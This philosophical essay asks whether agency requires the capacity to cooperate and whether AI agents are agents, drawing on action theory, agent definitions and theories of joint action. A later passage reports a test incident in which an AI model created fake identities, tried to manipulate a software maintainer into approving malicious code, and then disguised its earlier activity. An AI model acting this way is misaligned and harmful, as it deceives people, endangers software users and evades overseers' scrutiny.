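# Does agency require the capacity to cooperate with others, and can artificial systems have it?

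## What does it mean to say that agency requires cooperation?

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to or through. Philosophers use "agency" for the exercise of the capacity to act. The difference between acting and merely being moved can be subtle, as in an example of Donald Davidson's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* retells. A climber is holding another man on a rope and intends to loosen his grip to be rid of the weight and the danger. The intention unnerves him so badly that his hand opens. His intention caused his grip to loosen, as he intended, but he did not perform the action of letting go.

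Philosophers disagree about what something must be like to be an agent. On a functional account, a system is an agent because of what it does and how its states are organised, regardless of what it is made of or whether others recognise it as an agent. On a social account, being an agent, or an agent in the fullest sense, depends on having relations to other agents or being capable of them. Some proponents of this account say that nothing is fully an agent unless it can share reasons, commitments and undertakings with others.

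### The hermit and the conference

A hermit has lived alone in the mountains for thirty years without meeting anyone. She grows her own food, repairs the roof before the snow comes, and has a rule that she must read for two hours a day, which she sometimes breaks with regret. If a lost walker knocked at the door, she could give him directions, agree to share the cooking, and be annoyed if he left without washing up.

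A university lecturer is organising a two-day conference with an AI agent. The software compares venues, writes to the speakers, moves a session when an airline cancels a flight, and reminds her to approve the catering budget. She decides on the final programme and signs the contracts.

An AI agent of this kind is a software system built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. By itself the model only produces text. The surrounding software gives it the task, a list of tools (a search engine, e-mail, a calendar) and a record of what has happened. When the model's output names a tool, the software runs that tool, adds the result to the record and passes everything back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. In the terms of *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), the conference system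 is a delegated agent, meaning that it works on behalf of a principal, here the lecturer, within the authority she has transferred to it. Engineers call such systems agents whether or not they are agents in the philosophical sense.

On a functional account, both the hermit and the conference system can count as agents. The standard theory in the philosophy of action is a functional account on which, roughly, a being can act intentionally if its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way. This does not require other people, so the hermit qualifies. The software qualifies if something in it plays the roles of desires, beliefs and intentions, and functional theorists can disagree about whether anything does. *Against Coercion* (2026) formulates widely accepted criteria of free agency in functional terms and concludes that future AI architectures meeting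 them could be genuine agents, but it leaves open whether current systems are.

A social account of agency may count the hermit as an agent but not the software. This seems strange, because she does nothing with anybody, while the software works only on somebody else's project. The defence is that she could join another person in an undertaking and answer for her part in it, whereas the software only seems to. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal about legal liability, similarly describes AI agents as creating a "functional illusion" of shared activity. Whether the defence works depends on what "agent" and "cooperate" mean, and on which of several claims the social theorist is making.

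### Two vocabularies for "agent"

People disagree about the conference system partly because they use "agency" in different senses. Engineers need a word for software that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and *Reckoning with AI agents*, which summarises a 2025 symposium at Balliol College, Oxford, uses "agentic" in this way, for systems that can act autonomously and carry out complex tasks. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) warns software engineers that agency means something rather different in philosophy and ethics. *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) proposes using "agentic" for AI inspired by agency and "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce themselves. At present, only living things are agential in this sense.

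Both usages appeared at a symposium held on 22 May 2026 by IVADO, a Montréal consortium for AI research and its responsible adoption. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) records what the speakers said. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, who works on equality and social relations at McGill University, gave three marks of agency in philosophy: interactivity, adaptability and self-directedness. He argued that AI agents have the first two but are not self-directed, because other people assign their goals. Tegan Maharaj, an AI safety researcher at HEC Montréal, thought many of the disagreements were problems of translation and offered indicators that an engineer can observe, including long-term planning and direct impact on the world. The conference system is an agent to some degree by Maharaj's indicators, but it lacks the self-directedness that Cossette-Lefebvre requires, because the conference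 was the lecturer's idea.

The split did not simply follow the professions, though. Dominic Martin, an ethicist, and Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher, both looked for states that represent the world and states that motivate. Martin thought the threshold for agency might be lower than people often assume, while Hattiangadi held that present language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions at all. Their criteria for agency were nearly the same, so agreeing on a definition would not settle their disagreement.

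The speakers hardly mentioned cooperation in the conditions they proposed for agency. The standard conception of action, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, ties action to intention and reasons and doesn't mention communities. Facal therefore overstates the matter in the introduction by saying that philosophers typically understand agents as members of moral and political communities. A theorist who holds that agency is social is adding a condition to the standard conception and has to argue for it.

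### Coordination, joint action and partnership

"Cooperation" can also mean several things. The weakest is coordination, in which each party adjusts to what the other does while pursuing its own goal. Suppose another organiser has booked the hall next to the lecturer's, and the two stagger their coffee breaks to keep the queues apart, though each cares only about her own event.

In joint action, two or more agents do something together, as when two people carry a table up a flight of stairs. An onlooker may be unable to tell joint action from separate actions that happen to coincide, but the difference can matter a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on shared agency (2011) gives the example of someone who has put up with many small rudenesses from different people. It matters whether those people were acting together or the rudenesses merely piled up by chance. Philosophers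 call what makes the difference "shared intention", meaning whatever makes it true that *we* intend something, beyond what each of us intends alone. They have competing theories of what this is.

Partnership further requires that each party treat the other as more than a means and be able to hold the other to its part. Suppose two burglars carry a safe out of a house together, each planning to abandon the other at the gate. On a fairly permissive view of joint action they are acting jointly, but they are poor candidates for partners. Engineers often use the word "partnership" more loosely. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* traces its idea of a "symbiotic" assistant to J. C. R. Licklider's vision of human and machine coupled in one problem-solving partnership, but the two can be very tightly coupled without either owing the other anything.

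The conference system clearly coordinates with the lecturer, at least outwardly. Whether they act jointly is contested, and whether they are partners is even more doubtful. If the software books the main hall for two sessions at once, she may get angry at it, but she will complain to the company that sold it or blame herself for not checking.

We therefore need to ask separately whether the software acts, whether it can act jointly, and whether anyone can hold it to its commitments. The answers can differ, as they may for corporations. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts that a corporation signs contracts and answers for them in court under its own name, but that the philosopher Manuel Velasquez denies that any action originates in the corporation rather than in its members. If Velasquez is right, the law holds corporations to their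 commitments even though they do not act.

The claim that agency requires cooperation becomes interesting when "cooperation" means joint action or partnership. If it meant only coordination, the requirement would exclude very little, since a robot vacuum cleaner that steers around people's feet would meet it.

### Four ways to take the claim

The claim that agency requires cooperation is false if it means that agents must constantly exercise their capacity to cooperate, rather than just have it. The hermit would have stopped being an agent thirty years ago, and everyone else would stop whenever they spent an afternoon alone. Requiring only that an agent live among other agents is no better. Fourie mentions a proposal by Haidemariam that rests agency on four pillars, the last of which is sociality, meaning existence among other agents, human or artificial. If every agent had to satisfy that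 condition at every moment, the conference system would qualify and the hermit would not, which is the reverse of what a social theorist wants.

The remaining reading is that agency requires the capacity to cooperate, but "capacity" can mean either an ability one already has or the possibility of gaining it. The hermit has the ability but no opportunity to use it. A newborn lacks the ability but will acquire it if people bring her up, and an AI system that lacks it might acquire it if engineers rebuilt the system. If the possibility of gaining the ability were enough, the requirement would again exclude almost nothing, so the social theorist should require the ability itself. This implies that newborns are not yet agents in the relevant sense, which is easier to accept if the claim concerns only the fullest kind of agency.

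*Cause or constitution.* Participants at the IVADO symposium noted that human agency develops through socialisation and relationships. A functional theorist can fully agree, because this dependence is causal, like an oak's dependence on rain. Constitutive dependence is stronger. B depends constitutively on A when A is part of what it is to be B. A creditor depends on other people in this way. Whatever their upbringing, nobody can be a creditor without a debtor, because a debt is a relation between the two.

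Andrea Westlund draws the same distinction in the debate over autonomy, or self-government. By her account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most traditional theories can accept that people need relationships to become and remain autonomous. A theory is relational only if it holds that these relationships are constitutive of autonomy. Westlund thinks they are, because in her view autonomous agency requires an "irreducibly dialogical form of reflectiveness and responsiveness to others".

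Imagining an exact copy of the hermit, formed by chance this morning with all her skills but no past, helps to separate the options. If other people are only a cause of agency, the copy is as much an agent as she is, because it has reached the same state by another route. If past dealings with others are part of what agency is, the copy is not an agent. But if the *ability* to cooperate is the part that matters, the copy is an agent, because it could share the cooking with the lost walker as well as she could. So a social theorist can hold that the dependence is constitutive without requiring an agent to have had past dealings with others.

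The causal claim is true of human beings, but it settles little about machines because it does not rule out other ways of producing the same result. Language models also depend causally on society, since engineers could not have trained them without the text that people wrote for one another.

The claim that agency requires cooperation could apply to all agency or only to person-level agency. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose view the encyclopedia describes, count as a minimal agent any unified thing, distinguishable from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. Organisms as simple as bacteria qualify. Anyone who says that *all* agency requires the capacity for joint action or partnership has to deny that bacteria are agents, and arguments that start from promises and reasons don't help settle that question. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers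 who start from human intentional action find it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. Starting from joint action could only make this harder.

At the IVADO symposium, Jeff Sebo presented a scheme in which intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions to minimal agency, and rational agency adds the capacity to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and revise them in the light of reasons. A bold social theorist might argue that even intentional agency requires others. Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. If language requires other speakers, then intentional agency does too. Both premises are open to attack, and Davidson's opponents ascribe beliefs and desires to animals wherever doing so best explains their behaviour.

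The more cautious claim covers only person-level agency, the agency of beings that act for reasons they can state, weigh and answer for. This claim is easier to defend, but it risks being true by definition and so uninformative, because "answer for" already suggests somebody to answer to. To avoid this, a social theorist has to show that stating and weighing reasons require other people even when those activities are described without mentioning anyone else. Showing this would not refute the functional account of simpler agency. Alfred Mele makes a related point in defending the standard theory. He argues that it explains what it is to act intentionally, and that leaving out the more refined kinds of human agency is no objection to it.

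Agency may be a power, which belongs to its owner as eyesight does, or a standing, which others grant. The law distinguishes the two. Fourie explains that legal personhood is the status of holding rights and duties, while legal agency is the ability to create, alter or extinguish them through one's actions. A newborn, for example, has legal personhood but not legal agency.

If being an agent were a status that particular people had to keep granting, the hermit would lose it when the last person who remembered her died, even though nothing about her had changed. That version is about as implausible as requiring agents to exercise their capacity to cooperate constantly. A subtler version says that she keeps her status as a member of a community whose norms still cover her, whether or not anyone remembers her. The conference system raises the opposite difficulty. Legal personhood can go to anything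 that binding norms treat as capable of holding rights and duties, so a parliament could grant it to such software next year without changing how the software runs. A grant of status cannot by itself turn something that does not act into something that does. It may still be part of what makes a party answerable for an undertaking, because being bound to someone means that person has a claim.

The version most worth debating is that part of being a person-level agent is having the ability to act jointly with others and to answer to them for one's part. Its defenders can disagree about whether individuals have this ability on their own or need recognition from others to have it fully. The stronger version makes the same ability a requirement for any intentional action. The hermit meets the requirement in both versions. Neither version settles whether the conference system is an agent. Someone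 who accepts either one still has to find out whether the software has the ability, and someone who prefers a functional account has to find out whether its internal states play the right roles.

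## What does an agent need on a functional account?

Functional accounts agree that an agent pursues goals, but they disagree about what this requires. Some count thermostats as agents, while others require the ability to reflect on one's own reasons. They also differ on whether the definition of an agent refers to other agents at all.

### Dennett and the light switch

If Janine thinks it is going to rain and wants to stay dry, we expect her to take an umbrella, and we don't need to know anything about her brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and he calls anything whose behaviour we can predict with it an intentional system. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) build on his idea in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of research on software agents. They consider an agent to be a system whose simplest consistent description requires the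 intentional stance.

Dennett's account involves only the system and the person predicting it. He also recognises a higher grade, the second-order intentional system, which has beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires, whether its own or someone else's. The lost walker who thinks the hermit wants him gone is an example. But a first-order system, which has no idea that anyone else has a mind, is still an intentional system.

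The usual objection to the intentional stance is that it applies to too many things. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who says we can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, where flicking the switch is how we tell it what we want. Shoham answers that this description gains us nothing, because we understand the switch well enough to have a simpler one. For something as complicated as a computer, a full mechanical description may be useless in practice even if we have it, so it helps to describe the computer in terms of beliefs and goals.

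If agency depends on which description *we* find simplest, the switch is an agent for someone who knows nothing about wiring and stops being one when an electrician explains it to them. This is awkward for a functional theorist, who wants agency to depend on the system. It is better to say, as Dung does in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, that goals consist in objective patterns of behaviour, which the intentional stance helps us notice but doesn't create. A bacterium reliably moves away from noxious substances whether or not a biologist is watching. A pocket calculator has no state that it continuously seeks out or maintains, so it has no goals, even if someone insists on describing it as wanting to get its sums right.

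### How social is "social ability"?

The 1995 survey also contains a definition that seems to support the social theorist's view. Under Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency, which they consider relatively uncontentious, an agent is a computer system with four properties. It is autonomous, meaning it operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. It is reactive, meaning it perceives its environment and responds to changes in a timely way. It is pro-active, meaning it takes the initiative in pursuing goals. Finally, it has social ability, meaning it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of agent-communication language.

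Their examples suggest why they included the last property. In one, the air-traffic control systems of a country called Ruritania fail in freak weather, and the computers of neighbouring countries negotiate among themselves to deal with the flights. Building such a system requires programs that can communicate with one another.

Taken literally, though, social ability requires very little. Two programs that exchange messages in a common language have it, whatever they do with the messages. Wooldridge and Jennings also mention benevolence, the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and always try to do what others ask, but only as one of several further attributes that people sometimes discuss. They also list commitment and obligation, along with desire and intention, as attitudes that guide what an agent does. A commitment of this kind is a state inside one system, though formal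 models of teamwork link such states across several systems. It doesn't give anybody the kind of claim that the lecturer would have on a caterer who had promised lunch for sixty.

A few years later, one of the two researchers, Wooldridge, defined an agent in the 1999 textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* as a computer system capable of autonomous action in some environment to meet its design objectives. A thermostat is an agent by this definition, and so is a small program that watches for new e-mail and changes an icon on the screen. Only *intelligent* agents now need social ability, and it takes more than exchanging streams of bits. Other people have their own goals, so we often have to negotiate with them, work out what they want, and do things we wouldn't otherwise choose to do, such as paying them.

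The wording also changed, from agents that "interact" with others in 1995 to intelligent agents that are "capable of interacting" in 1999. The earlier wording would exclude a program that could interact with others but never does, and the later wording would not. So Wooldridge arrives at the kind of requirement the social theorist needs, an ability that an agent can have without using it. But the ability is still meant to serve the system's own objectives. A trader who reads her customers well and abandons every bargain as soon as a better offer arrives has plenty of it, and nothing in the definition entitles anyone to hold her to what she agreed.

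Later definitions mostly leave social ability out. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024. Only two mention other agents. One describes simulated characters who notice each other and start conversations, and the other includes the point that designers can use either a single agent or several working together. Neither requires the presence of other agents for something to count as an agent. Engineers can easily drop social ability because the other properties make sense without it. A social theorist has to show that at least one of those properties doesn't make sense without social ability, if only for person-level agents.

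### A mouse on the ice

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping the water, but it isn't trying to, and it isn't an agent on this definition. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay as it is and the water would run past.

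Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. If the mouse chooses right, it can reach the right-hand square and find the cheese there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or slip to the left and find it there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its total probability of getting the cheese is therefore 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left.

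Now suppose an experimenter changes the ice or moves the cheese, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out.

| Chance of going the way it chooses | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A mouse that learns to turn right in the first and last cases and left in the other two is an agent. A clockwork mouse that always turns right does just as well in the first case, so to tell the two apart we have to change what their actions lead to.

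The same kind of experiment shows what the mouse's goal is. The mouse responds to both the ice and the position of the cheese, but it responds to the ice only because its own position affects whether it gets the cheese. If its position had no such effect, it would have no reason to care how slippery the floor is. Its response to the cheese doesn't depend on any further effect of getting it, so Kenton and colleagues identify getting the cheese as its goal.

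Unlike Wooldridge, they don't count a thermostat as an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on whenever the room is too cold. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the rewiring, so on their account the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. The same goes for programs trained by rewarding good results, because the training process adapts but the finished program is frozen and generally doesn't.

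The thermostat lacks a process that adapts, and a training run can supply one as well as a designer can. Its agency therefore need not come from other agents, though a social theorist might think it does. Other agents appear in the theory mostly as things for a system to adapt to. In one example, a recommendation system changes its policy when people's opinions respond differently to what it shows them, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign that it is influencing those people in a goal-directed way. The people, like the ice, are part of what the system adapts to. Another example has two agents inside one program. A "critic" predicts how much reward each possible action will bring, and an "actor" picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to follow the critic's advice. They depend on each other completely, but neither has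 the other's goal, and they have no joint goal.

Kenton and colleagues count human beings as agents partly because people usually adapt when told in ordinary language that their actions now have different consequences. The language model inside the conference system is frozen too, which suggests that it isn't an agent, but the lecturer can get her software to adapt in the same way. If she writes that the booking tool has a fault and cancels rooms when it should reserve them, the software correctly stops using the tool without any retraining.

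But one could also say that it followed a single fixed policy all along, which takes account of whatever is in its record. If we built a clockwork mouse that reads a sign saying where the cheese is and turns that way, we could describe it either as changing its rule or as following a single rule with an extra clause. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) contains a mathematical version of this objection. The method that Kenton and colleagues propose requires a model that separates ordinary variables, such as which way the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as the rule it follows, but they don't define what makes something a mechanism. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and their algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them.

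As with the light switch, the answer depends on how we choose to describe the system. The experiments are still useful, because the live mouse turns left when the cheese moves and the rock does nothing, however we draw the diagram. But the definition can't settle the hardest cases, such as a frozen model that responds flexibly to new information, until we have an independent reason for distinguishing the policy from the information it uses.

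### Agency by degrees

These cases can be made less troubling by not looking for a single line between agents and non-agents. Fourie traces this approach to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who contrasts the standard theory of action with a view on which agency lies on a spectrum. Dung goes further and describes five scales. A system can be high on one and low on another, so it may make no sense to ask which of two systems is more of an agent.

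The most basic scale is goal-directedness. Things at the bottom seek out certain states and maintain them against disturbance, as all living things do, while those higher up work out what each possible action would lead to and how good that would be. Autonomy begins with the ability to start moving without a prompt, and increases as a system relies more on what it has learned and less on what its designer put in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's intervention. To plan, a system must have learned that something can be worth getting now because of what it makes possible later. Intentionality is acting for reasons, and Dung proposes that a being does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons and revise or endorse them.

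Only the first scale has a minimum that every agent must meet. A robot that picks its movements at random might need no help from anyone, but it isn't an agent, because it isn't pursuing anything. A thermostat may just meet the minimum, since it holds a room at a certain temperature even when people open the windows. There is then little reason not to call it an agent. We objected to doing so because it seemed to put a thermostat in the same class as ourselves, but its near-zero scores on the other four scales keep it in a different class.

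The hermit scores high on every scale. She has goals, starts things herself, mends her own roof, plans for the winter, and reconsiders her reading rule when she breaks it. The conference system plans and has tools, but it waits for instructions and the lecturer supervises it, which Dung would count as low efficacy. On the scales for autonomy and efficacy, a system scores higher the less it relies on other people's help. This makes sense if those people are supervisors, but it is an odd way to treat partners. Someone who can't get a table upstairs alone and persuades a neighbour to help has used a skill that none of the scales measure.

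The intentionality scale matters more to the dispute because it covers much of what person-level agency involves. Dung describes a being's ability to reflect on its reasons only in terms of what happens inside that being. If this description is complete, a being could reach the top of the scale without being able to answer to anybody.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed four scales to help governments and companies decide how closely to supervise different systems. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. Goal complexity rises from one simple aim to many subgoals that the system must balance and put in order. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. Each scale runs from 0 to 5. They rate four systems as follows.

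| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, producing text only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two language models date from 2022 and 2024, and much more capable ones now exist, but the comparison still shows that a profile belongs to a whole system. Giving a model tools or a memory can change the system's ratings even if the model itself stays the same. Others appear in these scales either as principals, who direct the system, or as intermediaries, through whom it affects the world when it can't do so itself. A system at the top of the autonomy scale would need neither oversight nor control, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't consider this a desirable aim, since the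 principal would lose control of it.

They suggest gauging goal complexity by the length of the tasks a system reliably completes, measured by the effort people need for comparable tasks. This doesn't show how much help or checking the system needed, so it is a poor guide to independence. Evidence about independence comes mainly from incidents. Fourie recounts one from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that looks for dangerous capabilities in new models. To achieve the goal its testers had set, Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model, researched the maintainers of some software, created several fake identities, and tried to manipulate one of the maintainers into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal, and one episode in a test can't show how often or for how long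 current systems work this way.

It does show that social ability can be very different from partnership. To get someone's cooperation, the model used what looks like reasoning about that person's goals and beliefs, which is very close to what Wooldridge asked for in 1999.

### What type of agent?

For Fourie, incidents like this raise the question of whose action it was. Scales of capacity don't answer that question, so his typology of August 2026 sorts agents by kind. It distinguishes moral from legal agents, individual from collective agents, and human from non-human agents, which yields eight types. Three are conventional, including the competent adult who signs a contract and the corporation that does so. Three are contested, such as a nation said to be morally responsible for an atrocity. The last two, which Fourie calls controversial, are the individual non-human legal agent and its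 moral counterpart. He thinks it unlikely that any AI system belongs to the moral type, whose threshold is especially high.

Unlike the earlier definitions, this one includes relations to others. Legal agents change rights and duties, most of which hold between parties, so a legal agent needs possible counterparties, as a creditor needs a debtor. But Fourie bases moral agency on inner motivation and intention, which again don't require others. His typology also has no natural category for a mixed team. He counts a collective as human only if it consists of human individuals, so if the lecturer and her software ever formed a collective agent, it would be non-human.

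### Whether language models qualify

The philosophers John Symons and Syed Abumusab hold that describing agency in degrees and dimensions is more realistic, and more useful in the ethics of AI, than setting necessary and sufficient conditions for it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, disagree. They accept that the traditional conditions are too close to human beings and exclude most animals, but they want better conditions for separating agents from non-agents because we treat agents differently. If a cat likes to push things off tables, we stop leaving mugs there. We rely on machines but don't trust them, and if language models were agents like us, we could give them responsibilities and let them work unsupervised.

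This shows that we have to make yes-or-no decisions, but not that we should draw the line in the same place for all of them. To decide whether to leave a mug near a cat, we need to know what the cat tends to do, which we could learn from a profile. Whether to trust someone with a responsibility depends partly on whether they can answer for it, and that has more to do with partnership than with acting.

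For van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, an agent's actions must always depend on its history, the actions available to it, and its surroundings, and must change these in turn. The agent must also form new goals while pursuing those it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that wants food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and then starts trying to crack open whatever it finds. The monkey couldn't have learned this alone, but in the model the other monkeys are part of its surroundings, along with the stones. An agent doesn't have to be conscious or alive, though some theorists think life is essential to agency.

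"Artificial Agency and Large Language Models" (2024) concludes that language models are not yet agents. One of its test cases, Coscientist, received an instruction to carry out a chemical reaction, searched the web for suitable conditions, and ran the reaction in a real laboratory. The paper classes it as closer to a tool, because people had prescribed its task and its means. A group of simulated characters in a computer-generated village comes closer to agency. Each character starts with a paragraph about its identity, then accumulates memories and makes plans. Inside the simulation these characters fit the paper's model of agency, and there is a case for calling them genuine agents there. But they retrieved the wrong memories or embellished them, and it was unclear whether the design would work in an open world.

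Both systems date from 2023, so the verdict is weak evidence about current systems. Creating fake identities in the Mythos 5 test looks like a new goal that the system formed while pursuing an old one. But van Lier and Muñoz-Gil could reply that an agent's goals must grow out of its own experience over time, and a single test doesn't establish this.

Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, thinks that people often start in the wrong place. Philosophers of action usually ask whether a particular movement was an action, as with Davidson's climber, which assumes there is already an agent. With AI, we must first ask whether the system can act at all. There is a clear difference between the conference software moving a session because a flight was cancelled and moving it because of a glitch. But that difference alone doesn't show that the first is an action, any more than the difference between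 a working thermostat and a broken one shows that the working one is an agent.

Wong describes two ways to proceed. In the architectural approach, researchers start with undisputed agents, find out what structure enables them to act, and look for that structure elsewhere. They risk mistaking a peculiarity of healthy adult humans for a condition on all agency, as philosophers may have done when they held that action requires language. In the behavioural approach, researchers can only observe a system and interact with it, as a biologist would with an unknown species. Appearances may mislead them, which is a serious risk when the system was trained on human writing.

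Another view is that a machine's agency is parasitic on ours, because the machine acts only on behalf of people or organisations. A relation to others would then be part of what artificial agency is. Wong replies that even a parasitic agent can act, so we still have to explain what its acting consists in. He also notes that people now converse with language models on a large scale, and that one could argue these conversations presuppose an agent on the other side. If this argument works, a system's dealings with us are evidence that it is an agent, but they need not be part of what makes it one.

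## What does acting together require, and must individual agents come first?

Most engineers define an agent without mentioning other agents, so a social theorist needs another way to connect agency to others, and joint action is an obvious candidate. If nothing could be an agent without the capacity to act jointly, these functional accounts are incomplete. But if joint action is only what happens when individual agents form the right intentions about one another, those agents must already exist, and acting together can't be what makes them agents.

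Suppose Ruth and Sam are painting their house together. Next door, the owner has hired two decorators separately, one for the front and one for the back. The decorators also get a house painted, and they adjust to each other by waiting for the hose or moving a ladder, but they aren't painting it together. John Searle draws a similar contrast, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells it, between people scattered around a park who run to a shelter when it starts to rain and dancers who make exactly the same movements as part of a piece composed for that park. Only the dancers are doing something together. Searle thinks the difference lies in what they intend, and most theorists have followed him in looking for it in people's intentions.

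### Bratman's painters

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), Michael Bratman tries to explain joint action using only what we already need to explain one person acting alone, namely plans. If Ruth lived alone and decided in March to paint her house in June, she would leave many details for later, but the plan would already put her under rational pressure. She would have to settle on the means in time, such as hiring scaffolding. She couldn't consistently also plan to spend all of June in Portugal. And she shouldn't reopen the question every morning unless she had learned something new. Some agents pursue goals without planning in this way, but adult humans generally do plan.

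A shared intention coordinates what people do and gives them a framework for bargaining, much as a plan coordinates one person's actions over time. Bratman describes five conditions that are together sufficient for a shared intention. Bratman (2014) had already applied them to two people painting a house, and for Ruth and Sam they are as follows.

1. Ruth intends that they paint the house, and so does Sam. It isn't enough for each to intend to paint and to expect that the other will.
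2. Each intends that they paint it partly by way of the other's intention that they do. This excludes what Bratman calls the mafia sense of "we're going to San Francisco together", in which one of us travels in the trunk of the car.
3. Each intends that their more detailed plans fit together, and that they respond to each other as the work goes on. If Ruth plans to paint the whole house green and Sam plans to paint it purple, they have to want a solution that both can carry out.
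4. Each will keep this intention if the other does, and otherwise, other things being equal, will drop it. Perhaps painting alone is no fun, or neither could finish alone, or they have promised each other.
5. All of this is out in the open between them.

The third condition requires Ruth and Sam to intend that their plans fit together. Bratman doesn't explicitly require that the plans actually fit together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* point out. Ruth and Sam can therefore share the intention while they are still arguing about the colour, and sharing it gives them a reason to settle the argument.

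The first condition largely explains why partners help each other. One decorator may confidently expect the other to finish the back of the house without intending it, so he can watch his colleague struggle with a short ladder without being irrational. Ruth intends that both of them paint, so Sam's part is among her own ends. If he can't reach the gable and she has the long ladder, she has a reason to lend it to him, because rationality requires her to take the means to her ends, just as it would if she were planning alone. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008) lists a disposition to help as a separate item among seven conditions, but derives it in the same way.

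Ruth and Sam don't need the same reasons for painting. In Bratman's example, one painter can't stand the colour and the other can't stand the mildew. They also don't have to think through the five conditions. Ruth may consciously think only that they are doing this together, as long as she is disposed to keep track of Sam's plans and to be annoyed with herself when she gets in his way.

Many philosophers have doubted that Ruth can intend that *both* of them paint. To intend something is to settle that one will do it, and if Ruth has settled that Sam will paint, Sam seems to have nothing left to decide. Bratman's answer relies on the fourth condition. Ruth knows that if she keeps intending that they paint, Sam will also intend it, and they will then paint. Sam knows the same about her. Each can therefore settle whether they paint partly by supporting the other's intention, without controlling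 it. Critics reply that Ruth is then predicting Sam's behaviour as she might predict the weather, which is an odd attitude towards a partner. But we often predict that reliable friends will turn up without supposing that they have no choice.

The fifth condition may be too strong. Theorists often express it as common belief: each believes the conditions hold, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) gives an example of what looks like joint behaviour without common belief, and proposes two weaker conditions that can replace it. This doesn't refute Bratman, who claims only that his conditions are *sufficient* for acting together. Other creatures might act together using different psychological processes.

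### Making the "we" basic

Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed a simpler way to build joint action from individual intentions in 1988. On their account, Ruth intends to do her part in painting the house, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that she and Sam mutually believe this. Searle's counterexample is a class of business graduates who have all learned from Adam Smith that selfishness benefits everyone. Each sets out to get rich, intending this as his part in helping humanity, and believes the others will do the same. They seem to meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions, but they aren't cooperating.

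Requiring also that each intend to do his part in something they do *together* would be circular, because it uses the idea we were trying to explain. Searle concludes in *Collective Intentions and Actions* that "we intend" is a primitive kind of intention, which can't be analysed into statements about what I intend and what you intend. On this view, Sam scrapes the window frames *because* he and Ruth are painting the house, and his intention to scrape derives from an intention whose subject is "we".

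This "we" is still entirely in Sam's head. On Searle's view, someone can have the collective intention "we are pushing the car" even when the other person is only stretching his calves against it, or is a hallucination. So acting together requires more than a we-intention. If Ruth's we-intention is for them to paint today and Sam's is for them to spend today at the beach, each has the right kind of attitude, but they have no shared intention. Searle doesn't explain how different people's attitudes must fit together, which most of Bratman's conditions specify.

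Tuomela later moved closer to Searle. In his mature theory, people who act together in the fullest sense do so in the "we-mode", which requires a group reason that all of them share. Ruth's hatred of the colour and Sam's hatred of the mildew would not be enough, because each is only one person's reason. They would need a reason that belongs to them as a household, such as the need to weatherproof their house before winter. This describes close-knit groups well, but it seems too strict as a condition on *all* joint action, since members of rival parties can pass a law together even when each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable.

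### A walk to the bank

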